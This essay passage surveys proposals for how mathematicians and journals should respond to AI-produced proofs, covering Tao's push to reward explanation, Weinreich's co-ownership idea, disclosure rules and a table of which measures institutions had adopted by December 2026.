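Tao called the declaration an excellent starting point. He wants mathematicians to give less prestige to whoever solves a problem first and more to those who explain, referee and reorganise results. These tasks belong to the later of his five stages, where he expects work to pile up. *The Fall of the Theorem Economy*, a summary of an essay by the mathematician David Bessis, similarly complains that mathematicians get no reward for explaining an existing proof better.

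Tao also suggests a strict rule of thumb that authors should not publish a result unless they can show they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. A talk is a good test because the audience can ask questions the speaker did not prepare for.

But if the rule applied to every kind of publication, it would have kept Levent Alpöge from releasing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, since he said he had not mastered the mathematics around it. Other people could shorten and explain the proof only because he released it. Heidari and Mohseni's label works better in this case, because Alpöge could have published the archive at once as verified but not understood, and a journal could have reserved its approval for an author who could give the talk.

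Daniel Litt, who helped explain the unit distance counterexample, is more relaxed about the future. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), he imagines a library in which superintelligent AI has already written every possible proof. Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and start reading at once. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he said, because the job is already to understand things.

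Litt imagines nearly the same situation as Heidari and Mohseni, a store of correct answers that no one has explained, and all three agree that the remaining work is to understand them. Litt expects people to want to do this, and the crowd of mathematicians at Jack Thorne's lecture on the Riemann proof suggests he is right about famous results. In describing his library, he doesn't explain who would pay the readers. He told Howlett that the profession's institutions were not adapting to what was coming. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), also thinks people should protect the ability to understand mathematics, and not leave problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

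### Weinreich's case for refusing AI

Weinreich rejects these proposals and calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics. Weinreich argues that Tao and others are wrong to treat the use of AI as inevitable, because mathematicians govern their own profession and can change what it rewards. Departments could reserve some jobs for people who don't use AI and give more weight to AI-free papers in promotions. Weinreich also doubts that explaining machine proofs will ever carry prestige, since checking large numbers of AI papers sounds boring, and considers people who only pass on AI explanations to be messengers.

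A boycott by mathematicians would not stop companies from publishing proofs, and many mathematicians would not join it. But the hiring proposal could be useful even to people who welcome AI. A field that kept some members who work entirely without AI would preserve the skills that Heidari and Mohseni worry about most, and could compare what those members can do with what their colleagues who use AI can do.

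Weinreich's most original idea is to replace authorship with *co-ownership*. Anyone could claim co-ownership of a paper, even years after publication, by showing that they understand it as well as an author should. Journals would organise the tests. Alpöge would not have qualified in November, while Liu might have by the end of the month. Although Weinreich opposes Tao's vision, co-ownership would give people who digest proofs the recognition that Tao wants for them.

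The tests would take a lot of time. Weinreich says that explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course. If that takes 40 hours with three examiners listening, testing one co-owner for each of OpenAI's 722 papers would take the examiners about 87,000 hours, or some 43 years of full-time work for one person. The profession could share that work, but this estimate leaves out the much longer time candidates would need to learn the proofs. It would make more sense to start with the results that other work depends on.

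### AI scientists within reformed institutions

Jimenez and colleagues want scientists to use teams of AI agents, which they think will extend what science can discover, and want institutions to change to make this safe. They divide the work between AI and people using the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of steps that existing knowledge puts within reach. AI would explore these steps, which they think make up the great majority of published research. People would decide which steps matter and come up with new ways of framing problems.

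Under one set of proposals, a paper produced with AI agents could come with a machine-readable record of what the agents did and a program that reruns the analysis. Journals could automate checks of code, data and citations so that referees can concentrate on ideas. A person would have to authorise any physical experiment that an AI system starts, and funders would support unusual methods so that laboratories don't all copy the same model.

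These measures would mostly help people verify results. Jimenez and colleagues also want science to reward understanding over volume, and they cite economists who warn of "knowledge collapse", in which AI weakens people's incentive to become experts. But they offer no test of whether a community has understood a finding. Their division of labour also depends on AI remaining worse than people at inventing new ideas, an assumption Heidari and Mohseni deliberately avoided. The two proposals could work together, with one providing the records that checkers need and the other helping people decide which results still need an explanation.

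### What institutions have adopted

Journals have adopted the simplest measures. Jimenez and colleagues report that many journals now ask authors to disclose how they used AI, and that publishers broadly agree AI cannot be an author. They also say that nobody can enforce disclosure and its effect on researchers is unclear. Disclosure practices still varied in late October, so *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) urged mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure.

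| Proposal | Adoption by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | Many journals ask for it |
| Keep authorship for humans | Publishers broadly agree |
| Penalise unchecked AI errors, such as invented references | The preprint server arXiv does this |
| Follow the Leiden Declaration | The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, but it is not binding |
| Pay people to explain AI results | OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences |
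| Label results as verified or understood | No known adopter |
| Require an expert-level talk before publication | No known adopter |
| Replace authorship with co-ownership | No known adopter |

Some smaller venues may already use one of the last three proposals, and Heidari and Mohseni's rules are only two months old. Mathematicians are also building places where such ideas could start. Tao lists *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed journal of recorded research talks. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) presents a website where mathematicians can openly discuss, correct and eventually validate results produced by AI.

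Readers can learn from the measures journals have adopted whether AI helped with a paper, but not whether anyone understands the result. A journal could start to address this by asking authors, when they submit a paper, whether any of them can explain without AI why the main result holds. If an editor doubted an author who said yes, the editor could invite that author to give a talk.
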